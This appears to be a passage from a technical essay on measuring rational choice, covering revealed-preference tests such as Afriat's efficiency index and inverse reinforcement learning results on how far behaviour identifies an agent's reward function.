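A single careless purchase among hundreds can make a consumer fail GARP. Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of the failure. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when every budget is multiplied by e.

In the original example, each budget shrinks from 8 euros to 8e euros. The bundle the shopper turned down cost 7 euros, so the contradiction remains as long as 8e is greater than 7. The index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 as waste, because the consumer spends more than she needs to reach her target levels of utility. On that reading, the shopper wastes up to an eighth of her money.

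But she may have stopped liking coffee in February. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) considers both possibilities and favours waste as the explanation because it can be calculated from prices and purchases alone, while a change of preference can't be observed. That practical advantage is a good reason to report the index, but it doesn't show that anything was wasted.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can miss violations that depend on an exact tie in cost. Suppose the shopper spends 8 euros on (3, 2) in January, when (2, 4) would have cost the same. In February she spends 10 euros on (2, 4), although (3, 2) costs 7. This violates GARP, but shrinking the January budget by any amount makes (2, 4) unaffordable and removes the contradiction. The index is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper.

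Afriat's index depends on the worst contradiction, so a shopper who slips once in 25 purchases can score the same as one who slips just as badly every week. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe three alternatives, which give quite different numbers for the original example. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, here one half. The money pump index is the share of the shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradiction, here 2 euros out of 16, or 12.5 per cent. The minimum cost index is the cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences one would have to ignore to remove the contradiction, here 1 euro out of 16, or 6.25 per cent.

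None of these measures a shopper's skill at getting what she wants, because the index shows only how closely her purchases fit some preference, which need not be hers. Someone who spends everything on coffee out of habit scores 1, even if she would enjoy tea more. Someone who lets a consistent shopkeeper choose for her also scores 1. A low score is better evidence about skill than a high one, but a shopper could also score low because her tastes changed between January and February, even if she chose perfectly both times.

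### What the budgets allow the test to find

Two purchases are a weak test even of consistency. In January the shopper can buy anything from 0 to 4 scoops of coffee and spend the rest of her budget on tea. The January and February budget lines cross at 2⅔ scoops of each. She could have afforded her January bundle in February only if it contains more than 2⅔ scoops of coffee, which happens a third of the time if her choices are spread evenly along the line. By symmetry, she could have afforded her February bundle in January a third of the time. Her choices violate GARP only if both are true, so random choices violate it one time in nine.

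If we treat consistency as the goal and evenly spread choices as the baseline, passing the test counts as −log₂(8/9), or 0.17 bits, of optimisation. A high efficiency index also means little, because a shopper who chose at random would score 0.9 or more about 93 times in 100.

Now suppose she has 20 euros to spend in February. Everything she could have bought in January is well within her budget, and any purchases that use up the 20 euros would have been beyond her January budget. She can't contradict herself whatever she buys, so passing the test is worth zero bits. This can easily happen with real households, because their spending may rise or fall a great deal while relative prices hardly move.

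Closer prices make contradictions more common but less severe. If coffee and tea cost 1.10 and 1 euro in January, and the reverse in February, random choices violate GARP 23 per cent of the time instead of 11. But the worst possible contradiction then gives an index of 0.91, whereas at the original prices it could be as low as 0.5. To find both frequent and severe contradictions, an experimenter needs many budgets that cross at different places.

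Stephen Bronars turned the comparison with random choice into a standard tool in 1987. His power index is the probability that someone who picked points uniformly at random along the observed budget lines would violate the condition, so it is 1/9 for the two budgets that cross and zero for the nested ones. The index follows a suggestion by the economist Gary Becker, who modelled irrational behaviour as random choice in 1962.

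But people who fail to maximise anything need not choose evenly. Crawford and De Rock describe a newer version that draws the random choices from what people actually bought. If real shoppers buy from the disputed third of each budget line only one time in ten, the chance of a contradiction falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 100, and passing is worth only 0.014 bits. Another alternative, which needs no random shopper, measures how much larger the budgets would have to be before a consistent record became inconsistent. For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), the budgets would have to grow by more than a quarter, so her purchases were far from testing her consistency.

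Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, combine the pass rate and the power in a single measure, using a formula that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had derived from axioms:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power).

The term in brackets is the pass rate expected from random choices. If 95 per cent of shoppers pass the two-budget test, predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89, or only 0.06. If 60 per cent pass a harder test that random choices pass 10 per cent of the time, predictive success is 0.5, so the lower pass rate is much better evidence for the theory. Zero means people do no better than chance, and a negative value means they do worse. With nested budgets everyone passes, and predictive success is exactly zero.

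Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change views of how well economic theory performs. The measure clearly improves on reporting the pass rate alone, but it still depends on the chosen baseline, and Crawford and De Rock acknowledge that other axioms would lead to other formulas. Subtracting one rate from another also treats a rise from 10 to 20 per cent as equal to one from 80 to 90, whereas a measure in bits would not.

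### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions on a computer, each time dividing points between two accounts by clicking on a randomly drawn budget line. The line set the rate at which they could exchange points in one account for points in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the decisions and one of its two accounts, with equal chances in both picks, and paid 0.25 euros for every point in that account. The 25 budgets make 300 pairs, giving many more opportunities for a contradiction than in the coffee example.

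The mean efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices. Slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, show the distribution.

| Percentile | Efficiency index |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.676 |
| 25th | 0.808 |
| 50th | 0.930 |
| 75th | 0.998 |
| 90th | 1.00 |

At least a quarter of the participants were therefore almost perfectly consistent, while a tenth had contradictions that could be removed only by cutting their budgets by nearly a third. An earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley found a higher mean, 0.954, even though its 50 budgets made the test more demanding. In the Dutch sample, older people, people on low incomes and people with less education scored a few percentage points lower on average.

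The experiment also shows that consistent choices can be poor ones. Suppose a line offers up to 50 points in account x or up to 100 in account y. Putting everything in x gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, while putting everything in y gives an even chance of 100 or nothing. Anyone who wants money should prefer y, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet a person who puts everything in x on all 25 lines has an efficiency index of 1, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only the points in x. Twenty-nine participants put nearly everything in the same account almost every time.

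Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay, swapping their labels should make no difference. The researchers added a mirror image of each person's 25 decisions, with the accounts exchanged, and computed the index for all 50. The choices of a person who always favours x are now inconsistent with their mirror image, which always favours y. The mean score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The stricter score is closer to a measure of skill, but it depends on knowing something about what participants should want, and a choice between coffee and tea has no such symmetry to rely on.

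When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The association hardly changed when the researchers added further controls, such as income in earlier years. They took this as evidence of a decision-making ability that applies in many areas of life.

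Chen and colleagues tested that idea more directly by comparing the same people's consistency in two settings. They obtained two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China and invited customers to an experiment much like the Dutch one, with 22 decisions. Among the 1,055 who took part, consistency in the experiment was not correlated with consistency in buying meat and vegetables on any of the four indices used.

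Within each setting, the scores were somewhat correlated. Another 302 customers made decisions about risk, about sharing money and about food, and those who were more consistent in one task tended to be moderately more consistent in the others. In the supermarket, correlations between types of food and between periods were mostly low. Choices there were also more random, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day, discounts and shopping experience.

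Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency consists of several skills. It is also possible that the supermarket records are too coarse to show a single underlying skill. The researchers combined each month's meat into one good with an average price, so a family that bought beef in one month and chicken in the next might look inconsistent only because of this grouping. The result held when they checked whether differences in the power of the tests could explain it. At the least, a person's score in one setting poorly predicts their score in the other.

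### When the menu changes the choice

So far, we have assumed that an option is the same thing on every menu. The economist Amartya Sen described sensible people for whom it isn't. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but she would have taken that apple if there had been a second one. Adding the second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. In another of his examples, a person likes cake but never takes the largest slice because he doesn't want to seem greedy. He takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if someone adds a large one.

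In a third case, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to stay for tea. He would have gone home if the host had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He has no interest in taking the cocaine, but the offer changes his mind because of what he learns about the host.

All three violate Samuelson's axiom, but none of these people seems confused. Choi and colleagues mention a more general form of the problem. A person's utility may depend on a factor the observer hasn't recorded, such as a reference point. The person's choices are consistent while that factor stays fixed, but may not be if it changes. In Sen's cases, it changes with the menu.

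The usual reply is that the observer has described the options badly, by counting the last apple and an apple that leaves one for somebody else as the same option. If the observer counts them separately, a single ordering fits both of the guest's choices. She ranks an apple that leaves one for somebody else first, taking nothing second, and the last apple third.

Suppose the options are a green apple, a red apple and nothing. There are four menus with at least two of these options, namely the three pairs and the full set. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one option from each menu, and only six of them fit a strict ranking of the three options. Someone choosing at random would therefore fit a ranking a quarter of the time, so finding that a person's choices fit one gives 2 bits of information.

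If "the last apple" counts as a different option from the same apple when another one is available, 16 of the 24 patterns pass, including the guest's, so passing provides only 0.58 bits of information. If every option's description includes the whole menu, "a green apple when the alternative is nothing" differs from "a green apple when the alternatives are a red apple and nothing". No option then appears on two menus, so all 24 patterns pass and passing provides no information.

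| How options are described | Patterns that pass | Value of passing |
|---|---|---|
| By the item alone | 6 of 24 | 2 bits |
| By the item and whether it is the last apple | 16 of 24 | 0.58 bits |
| By the item and the whole menu | 24 of 24 | 0 bits |

The reply is therefore right about Sen's guest but can't serve as a general defence of consistency, because an observer who can redescribe the options after seeing the choices can make anyone's choices look consistent. Manners explain her behaviour well only if they also predict choices the observer hasn't seen yet. For example, she should also leave the last biscuit, but take the last apple when she is alone in the house. If the visitor refuses tea because of what he has learned about the host, he should also refuse it when the host offers only tea but someone else has told him about the cocaine.

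The same applies to the shopper. If "coffee in January" and "coffee in February" are different goods, her purchases no longer contradict each other, but no other purchases could either, so the test has no power at any prices. The redescription may still be correct, for example if she has guests who drink coffee every January, but the observer would need to see her purchases in other Januaries to find out.

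## Inferring a reward function from a sequence of actions

A courier's first turn of the morning matters mainly because of the roads it leads to, whereas a shopper's choice is over once she has paid. An observer who wants to learn the courier's preferences has to work out how much the courier values the turn itself and how much the courier values what comes later.

The usual framework is again the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now. The environment is everything in this description except the reward function.

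Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns a high total reward under a known reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this, starting from a policy and an environment and looking for rewards that the policy would maximise. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for tasks such as walking and driving, which people can demonstrate easily but would struggle to describe with a reward function.

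### The rewards that fit a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 exactly which rewards fit a given policy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their condition applies to an agent that always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for rewards that depend only on the agent's state. Let R list the reward in each state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

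(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected discounted reward from starting there and following the policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the next state's average value under the policy with its average value after action a. The condition therefore says that no change of action at a single step would lead somewhere better.

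Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and an agent that can stay where it is or switch rooms always goes to room A and stays there. With γ = 0.9, room A is worth 10R(A), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Room B is worth R(B) + 9R(A). The condition requires A to be worth at least as much as B, which reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy this, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition in any environment and for any policy. Every state then has a value of zero, so all actions are equally good.

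Amin and Singh point out that watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the zero reward fits its behaviour in all of them too. They add that no method can be sure of recognising an agent whose reward really is zero, because such an agent might behave exactly like one that wants something. A method that always answered "zero" in that case would be wrong about the other agent. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right answer only for agents that do want something.

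Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, minus a penalty for large rewards. In the two-room example, the margin in each room is R(A) − R(B). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the score to maximise is

2(R(A) − R(B)) − c(|R(A)| + |R(B)|),

where c sets the size of the penalty. For any c below 2, the best choice is 1 for A and −1 for B. For any c above 2, it is zero for both, so too large a penalty brings the zero reward back. An agent that found A only slightly better than B would get the same answers. The rule is a convenient convention, and it gives no evidence about how much the agent cares.

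### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed a different way to choose. The observer lists features that might matter, such as the courier's driving time and the tolls paid, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The model's policy must match the courier's average on each feature. As Gleave and Toyer explain, any policy with the same averages earns the same expected reward as the courier, whatever the true weights are. Many policies usually match, so Ziebart takes the most random one to avoid assuming anything else about the courier.

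This policy has the form

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over all actions. To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, works out the resulting policy and compares the model's averages with the real courier's. If the real courier pays more in tolls than the model predicts, the program reduces the penalty for tolls and tries again. Ziebart's method infers a goal from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues adapted it to calculate MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour.

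The method treats departures from the best action as random mistakes. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer, and two actions with equal Q are equally likely. With β = 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. The zero reward therefore no longer fits every policy. If all actions leave the agent with equally many options later, the zero reward implies completely random choices, so a steady preference for one action would rule it out.

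The model also assumes that the agent likes to have options. Gleave and Toyer describe the agent as maximising its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Suppose one road leads to a dead end and another to a junction with ten further roads, and none of the roads carries any reward. With β = 1 and no discounting, the model predicts that the agent chooses the road to the junction ten times as often. If a real courier chose the two equally often, the method would assign the dead end 2.3 more reward (the natural logarithm of 10).

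Causal entropy differs from ordinary entropy when chance affects the outcome. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) develops the principle for problems in which information arrives step by step. Suppose that the second road leads by chance to one of ten villages, with no further choices. Ordinary entropy counts the randomness of the villages, so maximising it would again make the second road ten times as likely. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, so maximising it makes the roads equally likely. Without this correction, the model would give extra probability to actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

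Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives a probability to every reward function that fits the observed actions, rather than choosing one. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that it had worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods based on causal entropy had handled simulated robots. But those methods produce a single best answer, which doesn't show how many other reward functions would have fitted equally well.

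### Potential shaping

Maximum causal entropy selects one policy, but several reward functions can produce that policy. Potential shaping is a general recipe for making them. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for any state in which the run has ended. Then replace the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential as reward when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

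Suppose an agent starts in state S and rewards are not discounted. Action a leads to state X, action b leads to state Y, and the run ends one step later. An "action reward" gives 1 for a and 0 for b. If Y is assigned a potential of 3, the resulting "shaped reward" gives 1 for a, 3 for b and −3 for leaving Y. The total reward for taking b is still 3 − 3 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for leaving Y would have to be −3.33 to cancel the 3, because it comes one step later.

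A potential of −1 on X produces a "destination reward", which is 0 for either action and 1 for leaving X. All three reward functions make action a worth 1 and action b worth 0, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish them. Data could distinguish them if someone swapped the destinations.

| Reward | a leads to X, b to Y | a leads to Y, b to X |
|---|---|---|
| Action reward: 1 for a | a earns 1, b earns 0 | a earns 1, b earns 0 |
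| Shaped reward: 1 for a, 3 for b, −3 for leaving Y | a earns 1, b earns 0 | a earns −2, b earns 3 |
| Destination reward: 1 for leaving X | a earns 1, b earns 0 | a earns 0, b earns 1 |

After the swap, an agent with the action reward still chooses a, while the other two choose b. The mice in the T-shaped maze differ in the same way. The left-turner behaves as if it had the action reward, and the cheese-seeker as if it had the destination reward. The two mice behave identically while the cheese stays on the left.

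Maximum causal entropy doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Suppose the features are the two actions and the two departures. In the original environment, the agent leaves X exactly as often as it takes a, so we can't tell from the averages which of them it values. A program that starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them equally would give half the credit to the action and half to the destination. In the swapped environment, these halves cancel, and the program would predict that the agent is equally likely to take either action.

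This is compatible with the theorem that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, which *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) attributes to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The theorem holds if the shaping rewards depend on the states, but the shaped reward in the table still gives the 3 for action b after the swap. If the 3 were a reward for arriving in Y, an agent that takes a after the swap would receive it, for a total of 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, and would still do better than one that takes b. In the original environment, taking b and arriving in Y always happen together, so the behaviour doesn't show which of them is rewarded.

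### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues describe everything that a single environment leaves undetermined. They assume that the agent follows the causal entropy model with a known β, that its reward depends on the state and the action, and that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy. They prove that for any list of values v, one number per state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and those values:

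r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each has 400 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each square must add up to 1. The observer can freely set the other 100, which are the values of the squares.

If every value is zero, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability, divided by β. The agent then appears to take each action for its own sake, regardless of what follows. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has such an explanation, much as any fixed behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

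More data from the same environment would not remove this freedom. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for agents of this type, the error in the estimated rewards shrinks as fast as the errors of the standard prediction methods used. This helps in getting accurate estimates from limited data. But many rewards fit even a perfectly known policy, so a convention must still determine which one the estimates approach.

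The observer can narrow down the reward further by assuming that it depends only on the state. Suppose also that every action has a deterministic result. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The policy then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

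An agent that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step fails this test, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 2 from that of every white one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, since −2 one step later is worth −1 now and cancels the 1. If the agent may also stay where it is, it can reach both colours from the same square, so the links connect the whole board and the observer can identify the reward. The same change to the rewards would then affect behaviour, since a bonus on black squares gives the agent a reason to stay on one.

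A deadline can also help identify the reward. At the last step, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward. One step earlier, it also depends on what happens at the last step, and so on. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from how the policy changes as time runs out. The result requires that the reward does not change over time, that the observer knows the terminal reward, and that the agent's possible routes are varied enough.

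### Learning from several environments

Swapping X and Y gives the observer a second equation. In the original environment, a's advantage over b is the difference between the action rewards plus the difference between leaving X and leaving Y. After the swap, it is the first difference minus the second. The agent therefore gains half the sum of the two advantages from the action itself and half their difference from the destination. If the agent follows the causal entropy model, the observer can calculate both advantages from how often it errs. If β = 1 and the agent takes a 73 per cent of the time in both environments, each advantage is 1, which indicates the action reward. If it instead prefers b by 148 to 1 after the swap, the advantages are 1 and −5. The action itself is then worth −2 and the destination 3, as the shaped reward implies.

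Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors in the same environment, identifies its reward up to a constant if the two cases are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that any change to the state values that is undetectable in both cases must be the same for every state. The agent must have the same reward in both cases, and the earlier assumptions about the agent still apply.

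The swapped pair distinguishes the three rewards in the table but isn't value-distinguishing. Adding 10 to the rewards for leaving X and for leaving Y would change neither choice, because the agent always leaves one of them. But suppose a ends the run at once, while b still leads to Y. The agent then takes a under the action reward, because a earns 1 and b earns nothing, but takes b when the extra 10 for leaving is added.

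Nearly identical environments are of little use in practice. If the second environment swapped the destinations only one time in a hundred, the two advantages would differ by 0.02 times the value of the destination. A combined measurement error of 0.1 in the advantages would then cause an error of 5 in the estimate of the destination's value, compared with 0.05 if the destinations were always swapped. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity in general terms, since an observer always estimates a policy from limited data.

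Amin and Singh's result assumes a perfectly optimal agent, so it doesn't rely on mistakes. The agent's reward depends only on its state. In each experiment, the observer can choose where every action leads, and sees what the agent would do in every state. About log(d/ε) experiments are then enough to find the rewards of d states to within ε, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

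The observer first pairs off the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the paired state, so the agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates for the best state. With 100 states, it takes seven experiments to find the best state and another seven to find the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst or the best state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the reward for each state, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. About twenty experiments in total are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

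Amin and Singh accept that few observers have so much control. Someone who studies a mouse can build walls in its maze but can't make a left turn carry it to the opposite corner. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It might also like square y and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. An observer can test this with a maze that puts y much closer than x. If γ is 0.8, and the agent goes to y and stays there when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21 per cent) as much as x.

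Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks, from the available environments, the one that would eliminate the most candidate rewards in the worst case. They prove that the rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to eliminate nearly as many candidates. Computing the greedy choice exactly is usually impossible, so they approximated it in their tests by sampling mazes and rewards. The mazes were on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

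*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) aims to predict behaviour in new tasks. It observes that earlier work with several environments mostly tried to imitate the agent in those same environments, which doesn't require finding the true reward. For example, all three rewards in the table are equally good for imitation until the destinations change.

### Which ambiguities matter elsewhere

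*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity the data leave in the reward function with the ambiguity a particular use of it can tolerate. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes what a perfectly optimal agent does. For an agent that makes mistakes, it is equivalent to changing β, so an observer who doesn't know β can learn only the product of β and the rewards. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves behaviour unchanged if the agent acts forever or for a fixed number of steps. It can change behaviour if the agent can end the run, because a positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay.

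A more obvious problem is that the agent's behaviour provides little evidence about rewards in states it never reached, and a new environment might lead it straight to those states.

Skalse and colleagues found a less obvious ambiguity by allowing rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state. Under the causal entropy model with a known β, the policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the average reward for each action in each state. If an action leads to X or Y with equal chances, a reward of 4 in X and 0 in Y fits as well as a reward of 2 in both. In an environment where the action leads to X nine times in ten, the averages differ, at 3.6 and 2.

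A reward function can assign any reward to transitions that never occur and still fit the observed behaviour. In the original example, the agent never arrives in Y after taking a, so a reward of −100 for that transition fits the behaviour, but an agent with that reward would avoid a after the swap. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's, the affected actions can be given any average rewards by some reward function that fits the old behaviour. An observer can avoid this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but then has to justify the assumption, and potential shaping can still cause errors, as it did in the table.

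Another remedy is to ask for comparisons. If a person compares complete runs in the original environment, all three rewards in the table again lead to the same answers. But the person could also compare fragments of runs, such as leaving X and leaving Y. Someone with the action reward would be indifferent, while someone with the shaped reward and β = 1 would choose leaving X about 20 times as often as leaving Y. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length determine every reward except those for impossible transitions. Gleave and Toyer note that answering such questions takes more effort than being watched.

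This result requires people to make mistakes. Someone who always picked the better fragment would reveal only an ordering, but someone who errs more often when the fragments are close in reward also reveals how much better one is than the other. The observer can infer these amounts only if they know exactly how the error rate depends on the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal and rarely err in the way the models assume.

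## Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

An agent's mistakes can show how strongly it prefers one option to another, but only to an observer who knows how prone it is to mistakes. Judging that requires knowing what the agent was trying to do. Yudkowsky's plan in *Measuring Optimization Power* to infer preferences first and power second is circular, because inferring preferences already requires a view about the agent's power.

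### Two unknowns in one number

Suppose coffee and tea cost the same, and a shopper takes coffee on 80 per cent of mornings. In the logistic model of choice, also called Boltzmann rationality,

P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where β is again the rationality parameter and Δ is the utility of coffee minus the utility of tea. She takes coffee four times as often as tea, so βΔ = ln 4, or 1.39. Her choices reveal nothing more about either number, however many mornings the observer watches.

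| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | She slightly prefers coffee and chooses carefully |
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers coffee and makes some mistakes |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | She greatly prefers coffee and chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers tea and usually takes the worse drink |

A third drink narrows this down. If she takes tea over water by 16 to 1, tea's lead over water is ln 16 / ln 4 = 2 times coffee's lead over tea, whatever β is. So if a single β applies to all her choices, only a scale and a sign remain unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity of scale in competitive games, where multiplying the players' rewards and their randomness by the same number leaves their behaviour unchanged.

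Even the factor of two depends on the logistic formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that random-utility models are also plausible. In these models, a person adds a random disturbance to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the same choices imply that the second difference is 1.86 times the first.

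An observer who only wants to know what one person prefers can ignore the unknown scale, since utilities have no natural unit, but the scale matters when comparing how strongly different people prefer things. Suppose the shopper shares a flat with a man who chooses tea 80 per cent of the time, and they can buy only one drink. If both choose equally carefully, their preferences are equally strong. If his β is a tenth of hers, his preference is ten times as strong, and they should buy tea.

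*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives β a more concrete meaning. Suppose a person is content with an average result within ε of the best. The most random behaviour that meets this standard is logistic, and each ε corresponds to one β, with a smaller ε giving a larger β. But the shopper's shortfall from the best result is 0.2Δ, so the observer still needs Δ to calculate it.

Observing a choice whose rewards are already known does help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, notes that β can't be identified without such a calibration. Suppose the shopper sometimes chooses between 2 euros and 1 euro, and takes the 2 euros nine times in ten. Then β is ln 9, or 2.2 per euro, and coffee is worth 1.39/2.2, or 0.63 euros, more than tea. This settles both the scale and the sign, but it assumes that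 she wants money and that she chooses drinks as carefully as she chooses money. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the assumption of equal care for people who demonstrate a task to a robot. It fits separate rationality parameters to demonstrations given before and after the robot directs their attention to neglected features, while assuming that what they want stays the same.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

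In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) allow for every kind of mistake, not just the one kind that the logistic formula allows. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and carelessness. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in every state, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

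Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The one-line proof is that one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

Consider a woman who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. All of these pairs fit what she does:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants every cigarette |
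| Perfectly bad: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every cigarette and always does what she hates most |
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Weak-willed | Health above cigarettes | She wants to stop but gives in |
| Weak-willed, with every reward reversed | Cigarettes above health | She wants to smoke, but plans as if she wanted to stop |

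Watching an agent in more environments may not help to separate what it wants from how well it pursues it, because an unknown planner could respond to each new environment in any way. More environments did help to separate a reward for an action from a reward for a destination, but in that case the observer knew how the agent planned.

This ignorance can lead to large losses when someone acts on her behalf. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and a doctor must decide whether to take her cigarettes away. Either decision could lose her 2, the largest possible loss, because some reward function that fits her behaviour makes it the worst one. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which shows that, for every policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible, so no policy can do better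 than the coin toss in general.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advert gets a man to buy a product he had never looked at before. One pair describes a rational man who wants the product whenever he has seen the advert. Another describes a man whose wishes never changed, but who acted against them because of the advert. Both pairs fit everything he does, with and without the advert.

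### Does simplicity pick the sensible pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising long descriptions, with length measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not eliminate these pairs, even though most of them seem contrived. The same kind of penalty did work against orderings written after the event.

Applying the planner to the reward function in the shortest pair that fits the behaviour gives the policy, so the policy's description need be only slightly longer than that pair. Short instructions then turn the policy into each of the contrived pairs in the first three rows of the table. For example, "give 1 for whatever this policy does" produces the first reward function. Each of these pairs is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is the length of the instructions in bits. Similarly, reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the length of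 any pair by at most c bits.

The proof assumes a programming language in which c is small. This is reasonable because ordinary languages can express "find the highest" or "reverse the sign" very briefly, although, as before, someone could contrive a language in which c is large.

Simplicity fails here because a short description can show that behaviour has a compact structure without showing which part of that structure is what the agent wants. A goal and a map gave a much shorter description of the courier's mornings than a table of roads, but the contrived pair can use the same shortcut. Its reward, "Give 1 for each turn that a courier bound for the depot would take", is hardly longer than "reach the depot", and it contains both the courier's goal and the route-planning.

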